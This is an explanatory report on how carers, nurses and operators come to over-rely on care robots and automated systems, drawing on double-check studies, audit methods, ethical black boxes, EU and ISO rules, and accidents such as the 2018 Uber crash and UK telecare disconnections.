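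Such a design fits what carers ask for, but the interviews cannot show whether carers would still read the notes after three months. Akinrintoyo and Salomons have not interviewed people with dementia, whom the robot would wake, redirect or report on, but they plan to before they put a robot in homes for long periods.

### High ratings and low use

People can describe their own reasons well, and no sensor could have detected that a woman was afraid of hospital. But people are much less reliable at predicting their habits. The son in the opening example never decided to stop counting tablets. If a researcher had asked him in the first week whether he would keep it up, he would probably have sincerely said yes.

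In *Co-STAR*, good ratings would have been a poor predictor of how often people used the robot. Six participants rated its usability at 80.8 out of 100 on average, well above the usual benchmark of 68, and people expressed a good deal of trust in robots and almost no distrust. Yet they missed more sessions than they completed. Missed sessions often had to do with carers or equipment, so they don't imply that the ratings were insincere.

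A larger survey has a similar gap. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, showed videos of four kinds of robot to 298 people with healthcare experience in the United States, Mexico and Chile. The robots delivered supplies, lifted patients into bed, measured vital signs or helped people walk. On a seven-point scale, average overall ratings ranged from 5.5 to 6.6, while the intention to use such a robot within two years ranged from 3.5 to 4.9.

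Participants in Mexico and Chile liked the robots more than those in the United States did, but were less likely to expect to use them, perhaps because they doubted that their hospitals would buy any. Intention to use the robots is therefore a poor measure of distrust here. Nobody had seen a robot fail, so high ratings are also weak evidence of trust in its daily performance. The descriptions that participants read also presented benefits as facts, for example that the monitoring robot improved accuracy and reduced human error.

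In their written answers, participants raised concerns about dependability and the need for human oversight. Londoño and colleagues show that, before a robot arrives, healthcare workers think supervision matters. Researchers would have to observe the same workers to learn whether they would still look in on a patient after the robot had measured her blood pressure correctly 500 times.

### Whether relatives and nurses would visit less

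Older people and carers have warned that technology could lead to fewer checks by humans. Wangmo and colleagues interviewed 27 older people, 17 family carers and 23 professional carers in Switzerland about wearable devices, home sensors and a humanoid robot called Pepper. All three groups worried that people would rely on technology too much. The interviewers showed them pictures and a video, so most of their remarks were about imagined use.

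Some participants described how sensors and cameras might lead to fewer visits. Family carers and older people saw a benefit in sensors that could reassure a relative who would otherwise have to come and check. Professional carers and older people feared that nurses would use cameras to decide whether a visit was worthwhile. One professional contrasted this with an ordinary emergency alarm, which gives staff so little information that they have to go and see.

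A nurse who can see a resident on camera may therefore skip a visit that would otherwise have been necessary. This saves a wasted walk when the alarm is false. But when the camera shows a woman sitting quietly in her chair, the nurse may not learn that she has been there since breakfast because she cannot stand up. A care home that installs cameras could keep a minimum number of daily visits regardless of what the pictures show, and record the number made so that an auditor could see whether it was falling.

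Earlier research reported the same worries. Felber, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies*, reviewed 156 articles, 25 of which discussed responsibility. Some of these reported a fear that carers would shift responsibility onto the technology and become less vigilant. In others, carers expected extra work from learning the system, interpreting its data and responding to more alerts, while some carers expected relief. All three could happen in one household if, for example, a daughter answers more alerts during the day and her brother stops visiting because the house now has sensors.

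A professional carer told Wangmo and colleagues that it might be harder to take people's needs seriously when clear data contradicted them. The carer was anticipating automation bias that might affect their own work. For example, a watch may record eight hours of sleep for a resident who says she slept badly, because it counted time she lay awake. The carer could ask her how she slept before looking at the data.

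## Second checks and audits in hospitals and robot services

For decades, hospitals have had two nurses check the same medicine, which makes the double check the best-studied verification check in care. Researchers have watched nurses do this thousands of times and found that the nurses nearly always carried out the second check but hardly ever did it independently.

### Two nurses and one dose

In an independent double check, each nurse works out the answer without knowing the other's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that can influence the second, such as the name of the drug or the dose.

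Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms and should get 10 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, or 120 milligrams. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms and draws up 210 milligrams. If she holds out the syringe and says "210, all right?", her colleague can confirm that it contains 210 milligrams and still miss the mistake. A colleague who reads the chart and calculates the dose herself gets 120 milligrams and notices the error.

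In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers recorded what each nurse gave and how a second nurse checked it. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's chart, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and set out the steps in a flow chart. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1.0%), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for 231 (6.5%).

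| | Doses | Errors per 100 doses | Doses with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required and done | 3,332 | 72 | 41% |
| Double check required, incomplete or not done | 231 | 71 | 42% |
| Double check optional and done | 416 | 29 | 26% |
| Double check optional, incomplete or not done | 1,161 | 37 | 34% |

The error rates look alarming because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital rules, except early or late doses. Most of the errors had little potential to cause harm.

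Double-checking made no significant difference to errors where policy required it, but the comparison group had only 231 doses. Allowing for chance, double-checking might have cut the share of doses with an error from 42% to about 32%, or raised it to about 47%. The study also can't show whether independent checks work, because nurses did only 43, including optional ones.

The checking nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each dose, not counting the time her colleague took to find her. Across the 340-bed hospital, that came to about 133 nursing hours a day and 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

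Nurses also double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which a second check was optional, and those doses had significantly fewer errors. Nearly all these checks were primed too, so a primed check may help when a nurse asks for it. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked most often, perhaps because they were unsure. But careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes, and an observational study can't fully separate the effect of the check from the effect of the nurse's care.

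### The wider evidence on double checks

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors or harm. Of the three studies they rated as good, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

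In one of the good studies, Douglass and colleagues planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug among the supplies that 43 pairs of nurses used to treat a simulated patient. The wrong dose was caught by 33% of the pairs who had to double-check and 9% of the others. The wrong drug was caught by all of the double-checking pairs and 54% of the others. However, the two groups handled different drugs, and the double-checking group had insulin, which nurses may already treat with more care. Even so, two thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the wrong dose. In some pairs, the first nurse voiced a doubt and the second wrongly reassured her.

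In a trial that Kruse and colleagues ran on Australian geriatric wards in 1992, nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. Single-checking saved about 17 hours per 1,000 doses, so double-checking took about 20 extra hours of work for each error it prevented. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers found errors only through charts and incident reports, which miss many. The Sydney observers recorded hundreds of errors per 1,000 doses. The patients and definitions differed too, but the number of errors found in a robot audit is likely to depend heavily on how the auditors look for them.

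The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, disputed the conclusion that some readers drew from the review. In its reply, PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the institute noted that almost half of the 13 studies measured only compliance and that most did not separate independent checks from primed ones. It recommends independent checks for selected high-risk medicines. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a 1998 study of dispensing in which an independent check caught 95% of errors and cut the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. Independent checks may work better in dispensing than on a ward, since a pharmacist can examine a finished package without the first person present.

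*SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to replace routine double checks with a careful single check in six services at three British National Health Service trusts. New or temporary staff can still ask a colleague to check one difficult step, such as a complex calculation. The study will test whether wards can make the change, but a later trial would be needed to test whether it is safe.

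### When the robot goes first

After a robot announces "dose given", anyone who checks the dose is primed to expect that it was given. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (*Lean back or lean in?*, 2023) tested a similar arrangement with 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. About half worked alone. The others received images that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with a red mark around each defect it had found. The marks were correct for the first 240 images. In the last 80, the robot left five defects unmarked.

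People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while people checking after the robot found 3.3. The two groups spent about the same time on each image and uncovered about the same amount of it, so a supervisor who looked only at their time and mouse movements would have thought them equally thorough.

The primed check still reduced the share of defects that went undetected. The robot missed five of the 96 defects (5.2%), and 1.8% remained undetected after the primed check. If the second inspectors had done as well as the people working alone, 0.8% would have remained.

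Priming does less harm in some settings. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched noisy images for a rare letter, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. Second inspectors in one experiment saw nothing of the first inspection, while those in the other saw marks that were correct for the first three quarters of the session and then stopped appearing. In the last quarter, pairs found 70% of the targets in the experiment without marks and 67% in the one with marks. People working alone found well under half in both.

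Second inspectors who saw marks spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds compared with 8.9), but they found about as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone. Cymek contrasts this with an earlier experiment in a simulated chemical plant, where people had several tasks at once and those who saw a reliable partner's results cut their own checks sharply. A carer who is cooking while the phone rings is more like the plant operator than like someone with a single task.

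Hiding the robot's message until the son has entered his own count reduces the priming, but his memory of months of correct messages can still influence him. A visiting nurse who has never seen the app would be a better second checker if she counts before anyone tells her how the week went.

Letting people decide when to check, which the Sydney results might seem to favour, could suit a new nurse who knows she is unsure of a dose, but not a son who overtrusts a robot. His checks should follow events that he can't overlook, such as a refill, a new prescription or a software update.

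### How to audit a robot and its users

Suppose a care agency runs 40 tablet-dispensing robots. Each is due to give 60 doses a month and misses one dose in 500 on average. Together, the robots miss about five of the 2,400 doses each month.

The auditor first chooses a sample. She would do better to pick homes than individual doses, because one count of the tablets left in a box covers every dose since the last refill. Ten homes cover 600 doses a month and give her a 70% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 18% if she examines 100 doses picked at random. She should draw most of the homes at random, then add a few where the robot has just had an update or a new prescription.

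Next she compares the robot's log with records that it did not produce, such as the tablets left in the box and the pharmacy's deliveries. A count shows only how many tablets remain, so a missed dose and a double dose cancel out. If the household has a separate sensor in the cup, its record can help to tell a missed dose from a double one.

She then scores the robot and the people separately. Suppose the audit covers ten homes for three months, or 1,800 doses, and gives these results:

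| What the auditor counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Doses that went missing | 6 of 1,800 |
| Missing doses that the robot logged as given | 4 of 6 |
| Wrongly logged doses that the family overlooked | 3 of 4 |
| Weekly counts that the families actually made | 52 of 130 |

The first two rows describe the robot and the last two describe the people. A sample of four is too small to show much about how well families notice failures. With three out of four, the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The last row is more useful because it measures reliance even in a home where nothing went wrong. A family that made two of its 13 weekly counts has largely stopped checking. Planted faults would show whether the families that do count are paying attention.

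Auditors should not accept a signature as proof of a check. In Sydney, an audit would have found 94% compliance with the policy if it measured whether a second nurse took part, but 1% if it measured whether that nurse checked independently. Recordings don't help either if nobody reviews them, which was also a problem with the operator of a self-driving test car in a fatal crash in 2018.

Finally, the auditor reports back to the families and the robot's operator, agrees on changes and repeats the audit. Missed checks often have practical causes. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped double checks because of interruptions, time pressure, crowded medicine rooms or the lack of a second nurse. Some also thought the risk was low. Barcode systems that let managers audit the checks raised compliance, but the few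 evaluations were inconsistent. If care home staff skip their robot checks at seven in the morning, changing the rota may help more than reprimanding them.

### What feedback from audits achieves

Telling health workers how they performed usually improves their work a little. The 2026 version of Cochrane's review *Audit and feedback* covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. Most of the trials gave feedback to doctors, often on prescribing or ordering tests.

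Across 558 outcomes from 177 of the trials, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so at least a quarter showed no improvement. When the reviewers gave more weight to larger trials, the average improvement was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). Many trials combined feedback with training or reminders, and trials with more of these additions tended to show larger gains.

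For the agency with 40 robots, such gains would be modest. If families make 60% of their weekly counts, an improvement of 2.7 percentage points would add 56 counts a year across all the homes, and one of 6.2 points would add 129. The audits take days of skilled work, so they are easier to justify if they also find robots that need repair. The trials of feedback to doctors did not measure that benefit.

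Feedback worked better when it showed people their own results instead of their team's, compared them with the best performers or a benchmark, and included an action plan. It also helped if the feedback came from a respected colleague who already knew the recipient. For the son, this suggests that the nurse who visits his mother could talk with him, compare his counts with those of families who keep theirs up, and agree with him on a time for the next count. A monthly e-mail with the agency's average would probably help him less.

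Trials that gave feedback repeatedly had smaller effects than those that gave it once, which surprised the reviewers. Because this compares different trials, it doesn't prove that repetition makes feedback less effective. Researchers may have repeated feedback when a habit was hard to change. The agency has a separate reason to repeat its audits, because a robot that passes one may be failing six months later.

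### Black boxes for robots

An auditor or accident investigator needs a record of what the robot sensed and did. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted a technical standard for it in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*.

The box stores dated and timed records of the robot's sensor readings, the commands to its motors, the motors' actual positions, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect how the robot behaves. The box has its own clock, in case the robot's is wrong. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

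Comparing commands with actual positions could help detect some failures of the tablet robot. If the motor was ordered to open the outlet but the outlet stayed shut, the box would record both the order and the outlet's position. If the outlet opened but a tablet stuck above it, the command and position would match, and only a camera picture of the cup would reveal the problem.

The draft makes camera pictures, battery level, motor data and decisions optional. In the records of the robot's operation, it requires little beyond the time and a checksum, a code used to detect damaged data. A manufacturer could therefore comply with a box that holds almost nothing an auditor needs. Buyers should ask which optional records the box keeps.

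How long a robot's recorder keeps its data also matters. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders may hold as little as 30 seconds. That is enough for a crash that people notice at once. But if a robot delivers tablets 60 times a month, 25 hours of data would cover only the last two or three doses. To support a quarterly audit, the robot would need to save a short record of every delivery for at least three months, perhaps with a picture of the cup.

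Even a complete box stores whatever the robot's sensors register, right or wrong, so the auditor still needs the tablet count.

Researchers have tried the box mainly in staged accidents. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot. Other volunteers then interviewed the injured person and witnesses and compared their accounts with the box's data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it. The exercise tested investigation after harm has occurred. No published field trial appears to have tested the box in routine audits for silent failures.

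Published audits of care, delivery or hospital robots in everyday service are also scarce, and none appears to measure reliance. The closest is the analysis of the Hobbit robots' logs, but it did not cover how often relatives checked on the users.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Two international standards and two European Union laws address parts of this problem. ISO 13482 covers robot design, and ISO 31101 covers how organisations run robot services. The EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act set duties, mostly for manufacturers. None of the four appears to require anyone to measure how much people rely on a robot.

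| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots in the 2014 edition, and service robots at home and at work in the second | Second edition at final draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO 31101 | Safety management by organisations that provide services with robots | Voluntary, in force since 2023 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU, including many service robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
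| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk AI systems | For AI built into products, August 2027 at the earliest |

The second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, excludes industrial and medical robots. Whether it would cover a tablet robot may therefore depend on whether the manufacturer sells the robot as a household helper or a medical device. The standard's subjects include physical contact between robots and people, and the reliability of safety functions. A robot could meet such requirements and still bring an empty cup. The 2014 edition includes robots that carry people, but ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft that went out for comment, sets no requirements for carrying them.

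ISO 31101 comes closer to addressing overtrust, because it concerns the people who run a robot service. Like other ISO management standards, it requires an organisation to plan for risks, train its staff, monitor its performance and audit itself. An internal audit could easily include the number of checks staff made, but the organisation has to choose to count them. The standard does not cover a family that buys its own robot.

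The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. For machines that learn or work with some autonomy, it requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. The data is meant to let national authorities verify that the machine complies, so the regulation doesn't give families or care agencies a right to see it.

The regulation also requires a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery where relevant. The function must alert a supervisor to dangerous situations, and the machine must not operate if the function is inactive. This resembles the heartbeat described earlier, except that a missing signal stops the machine. If a robot that delivers medicine stops, a patient could miss a dose, so the lost connection would also have to trigger a message to a person.

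Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Manufacturers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it stay aware that they may rely too much on its output. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output and stop the system. The law doesn't specify how to show that this awareness changes what overseers do, and a warning alone had little effect on the students in the Berlin life-support experiment.

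The same article requires a second check for certain high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as a face. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The rule does not extend to care robots. The Sydney study suggests that even where the rule applies, an inspector should check whether the two people really work separately.

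A robot's AI counts as high-risk if, for example, it performs a safety function in a machine that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of these robots, because the duties for such products begin in August 2027 under the text adopted in 2024. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

Once the duties apply, organisations that use a high-risk system will have to assign trained people to oversee it and keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is long enough for a quarterly audit. The Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the son would have neither duty if he had bought the robot himself, but a care agency that ran a high-risk robot for his mother would have both.

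## Accidents in which a check or an alert failed

Uber's self-driving test cars had trained operators and cabin cameras, yet one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Investigators examined both the operator's supervision of the car and Uber's oversight of the operator. No comparable investigation of a care robot appears to be public.

### A test car and its only operator

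The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself around an 18-kilometre test route. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber expected the operator behind the wheel to watch the road with her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

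Uber's test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the software driving. Even if the software had driven all 50,000 runs without hitting a pedestrian, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about one such collision per 17,000 runs.

Shortly before ten at night, a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

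| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | About to look up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
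| 0.02 | Still travelling at 63 km/h | Starts to steer |

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

When the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Without the delay, the alert would have come about 22 metres away, still too close for a person to react and stop. Earlier in the trip, the car had warned the operator that it was about to hand back control, and she took control three seconds later. An alert could therefore regain her attention, but this software could not recognise the danger early enough for an alert to help.

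The car also had Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which used separate sensors. Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Any alert therefore depended on Uber's software detecting its own error.

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. Records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. According to WSIU (2023), which reported her guilty plea to a felony, her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on a second phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

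The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, but the NTSB analysed her glances on only one trip, so its report cannot show whether she had watched the road closely in her first weeks and gradually stopped, as many people did with the pet-feeding robot.

### Recordings that supervisors rarely watched

Uber filmed its operators with a camera in each car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had never received a reprimand, and she had earned an award for her performance in late 2017. The award criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which could be judged without checking whether she watched the road.

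Between April 2017 and February 2018, the few reviews that took place found 18 operators breaking Uber's ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because it kept records only of reviews that found a violation, nobody can calculate what share of reviews found one or tell how common phone use was.

Regular reviews would have been feasible. The Tempe site had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Watching a random ten-minute clip of each operator every week would have taken 42 hours, or about two hours and 40 minutes per supervisor. A clip from the fatal trip would very probably have shown the operator looking down, though nobody knows whether clips from her earlier trips would have too.

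About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The second person had used a laptop to note unusual events, and a new tablet made that simple enough for the driver to do alone. The change let Uber run more cars. The NTSB concluded that it also removed a safeguard, since a second person can spot a hazard and remind the driver to watch the road. It is unclear how much the second person helped, because they had another task and the hospital studies show that two people can take part in a check without checking independently.

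Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a top speed of 40 km/h. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber had removed the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. A new camera sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it gave no figures on whether operators looked away less often. Uber changed so much at once that a safer record afterwards would not have shown which change helped.

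### A police robot whose button did not reach the police

The Tempe operator had months of experience with her car, but Cogo Guebara trusted a patrol robot in Huntington Park, California, because of how it looked. The robot was about five feet tall, with "POLICE" written on its body and an emergency button.

NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reports that when a fight broke out in the car park, Guebara ran to the robot and pressed the button repeatedly, but the robot told her to step out of the way. She crouched in front of its camera in case it needed to see her face. When that didn't work either, Rudy Espericuta, who was with her, phoned 911. The robot continued along its route, pausing now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, a woman with a bleeding head left in an ambulance.

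The button was not connected to the police. Cosme Lozano, the city's police chief, said its calls went to Knightscope, which built the robot and leased it to the city. Only Knightscope could see the robot's live video. NBC News does not report whether anyone at the company received Guebara's call.

Lozano, the police chief, already knew where the button's calls went, so a test would not have given him any new information. The people in the park did not know, and the police had put up no sign about the robot. Lozano explained that they did not want to advertise features that were not yet working. But the word "POLICE" and the visible button already implied that the robot could call the police. A cover over the button or a sticker saying "Not connected, call 911" would have cost almost nothing.

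A Knightscope executive confirmed that the public's uncertainty about what the robots can do is part of how they deter crime. The same uncertainty may lead a witness, as well as a thief, to overestimate the robot. A man who worked at the park's snack bar said that people felt secure with the robot there and could leave their children. A visitor asked whether she should still call 911.

As of the 2019 report, the police were still planning to route calls to their own dispatch centre and then put up signs. It is unclear how much harm the unconnected button did, because the report does not say how long Guebara spent pressing it or when the woman was hurt. A working button might not have prevented her injury. Espericuta also had a phone to call for help, but someone lying on the floor at home may not have a second way to call.

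### British alarms cut off from their call centres

In Britain, some alarms lost their connection without any fault in the device. According to the UK government's *Telecare National Action Plan*, an estimated two million people in the country use telecare, mostly pendants and other alarms linked to a monitoring centre. Many of these alarms send their signals over analogue telephone lines, which the industry is replacing with digital ones. *On hold* (2025), a working paper on the change, reports that the original deadline of 2025 was postponed to 2027, partly because of concern about telecare users.

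The telecoms regulator Ofcom fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for its treatment of telecare customers between August 2022 and December 2023, during the move from analogue to digital landlines (Ofcom, 2025). The company had failed to identify and record many of these customers properly, so they did not get the help they needed with the move. It also disconnected telecare customers who did not engage with the process, although it knew the risks. While a line was disconnected, the alarm could not reach the monitoring centre, and a customer who seldom used the telephone might not have noticed until she needed help.

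Virgin Media treated a customer's silence as a reason to cut the line, whereas a daily check-in treats silence as a possible sign of trouble. Someone who doesn't answer letters about her telephone may be ill, confused or in hospital, and she may need an alarm more than most customers do. BT was more cautious. The UK government's *Telecare stakeholder action plan* (2023) reports that BT would not include known telecare users in its bulk moves to digital lines until March 2024. This protection also depended on accurate records, because it covered only the users BT knew about.

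Virgin Media reported the serious incidents that led to the investigation. The scale of the harm is still unknown. Ofcom wrote that the company had put thousands of people at direct risk, but BBC News' *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'* notes that neither Ofcom nor the company gave an exact number or said how long the risk had lasted. Virgin Media later contacted 42,991 telecare customers to help with the change, but it is unclear how many of them had lost their connection. Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media’s compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023) made no finding on a separate rule about uninterrupted access to emergency services, because Ofcom prioritised the treatment of vulnerable customers.

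Virgin Media now keeps trying to reach customers who do not respond. The UK government set out a wider safeguard in *Vulnerable people using safety alarms to be better protected*. Nobody with telecare should move to a digital line until the telephone company, the telecare provider or the customer has confirmed that the alarm is compatible and works. The customer's confirmation could be weak evidence. She may say her alarm works because its light is on, which shows only that it has power.

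An alarm call may not get through even when the line is connected. Community Care's *Government unveils plan to prevent risks to telecare users from digital switchover* (2025) reports that the reliability of older alarms on digital lines depends on the model, the type of line, the telephone company and the equipment at the monitoring centre. Ten alarm models, five kinds of line and four kinds of receiving equipment, for example, would make 200 combinations, before counting different telephone companies. The government and the telecare trade body were collecting results from device tests in 2023, but a good result for one combination doesn't guarantee that another will work.

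A test call from the customer's home checks whether her alarm, router and phone line work with the monitoring centre. One should follow the switch to a digital line and any later change of router, alarm or monitoring centre. Ofcom's published account does not mention any such test for the customers whom Virgin Media disconnected. A monthly test call or a heartbeat signal could have revealed the dead lines.

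Someone also has to be responsible for the test. *On hold* describes confusion over how national government, local councils, telecare providers and telephone companies should divide responsibility for telecare users during the change. Even if each did its part correctly, a user could still be left with a pendant that reaches nobody. A home robot that sends alerts through the family's router to an outside call centre would depend on a similar chain of companies.

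### When the line works but help comes too late

Inquests into deaths at home show failures at other points in the chain. In England and Wales, a coroner who believes action could prevent further deaths must report the concern to those able to act.

Anoush Summers, who was 77 and prone to falls, died of hypothermia in January 2024 after a fall at home. BBC News' *Council warned over broken alarm after woman dies* reports the finding that the lack of a working wrist alarm delayed her discovery and probably contributed to her death. Her care agency, Supreme Care Services (2024), wrote in its response to the coroner that she had told the agency the alarm was not working. A check does little good unless the person who learns of a fault repairs it or makes sure that someone else does.

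In another case, the alarm call reached the operator but the fire brigade came too late. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Caroline and Bernard Cleall Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2025) concerns a house fire in which two people died. The operator sent the service's own responders, who called the fire brigade only when they arrived and found the fire. The fire service wanted telecare packages to include, by default, a smoke detector that automatically alerts the operator to a possible fire.

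A written procedure can be at fault even when staff follow it. In a response, the Telecare Services Association (2025) reported the coroner's findings on the death of a person known as YZ. The operator who took the call was properly trained and followed his instructions, which matched the guidelines most of the industry uses. After the death, his employer changed its procedure for calls. Auditors who checked only whether operators followed the rules would have passed that call, so audits also need to cover whether the rules lead to the right help.

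An alarm service can also become inadequate as its user's needs change. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reginald Cauthery Prevention of future deaths report* (2022), agencies working with Cauthery knew that his mobility was getting worse and his fire risk was increasing, but nobody reviewed his telecare. If a family chooses a robot's alerts while their mother can still walk to the door, they should review those alerts when she no longer can.

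### Few public reports about care robots

It is hard to find public reports from 2025 and 2026 of care, hospital or home robots, or exoskeletons, harming people who relied on a function the device lacked. The exoskeleton accident that Winfield and colleagues investigated was staged, so it is not evidence that such accidents happen.

A columnist for Mint describes a humanoid robot that lost its remote connection during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing. It fell on its back with its limbs jerking, and technicians had to pin it down to switch it off. The column mentions no injuries. The columnist argues that home robots need a physical switch that cuts power to the motors and works without Wi-Fi or the robot's software. Such a switch would be independent, as a good check is, but an older person might be unable to reach it on a thrashing robot.

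*给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (2026), a commentary in People's Daily Overseas Edition, urges patience with home robots and asks for clear rules on liability when a robot fails to report an older person's fall or delays a call for help. It does not describe an actual case.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that care robots are safe, because few homes have one and failures there are easy to overlook. People saw another Knightscope robot after it fell into a fountain, so NBC News could report it. But if a care robot brings a woman several empty medicine cups and she then has a stroke, her doctor may never learn about the cups. Her family may blame her memory, and the robot's log would list every dose as received.

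### Comparisons that accident reports lack

Investigators usually start with an accident and work backwards, so they rarely see the places where the same weakness caused no harm. Suppose ten care agencies have serious accidents with robots, and nine of them had never tested their alerts. If nine in ten agencies without accidents had never tested theirs either, the accidents would provide no evidence that testing prevents harm.

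Hindsight also makes some remedies look better than they are. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. But by then its engineers knew about the crash and had changed the software to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the simulation doesn't show how the software would respond to a situation they hadn't anticipated.

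The evidence for Volvo's emergency braking is stronger, because Volvo had designed the system before the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, then tested a real car of the same model with a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

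Investigators can calculate a car's braking distance, but they have no comparable test of whether supervision, such as a reprimand, would have kept an operator's eyes on the road two months later. Uber retrained nine of the operators it caught with phones, and the NTSB's report does not record whether they stopped using them.

Operators of care robots could collect better evidence before anyone gets hurt. If the agency with 40 robots tested every alert once a month, from the button to the person who answers, it would have 480 results a year. Twelve failures would be a failure rate of 2.5%, and the agency could see whether they came from flat batteries, dead lines or unanswered telephones. To learn whether the tests change how much families rely on the robots, it would have to count the families' own checks before and after the tests began.
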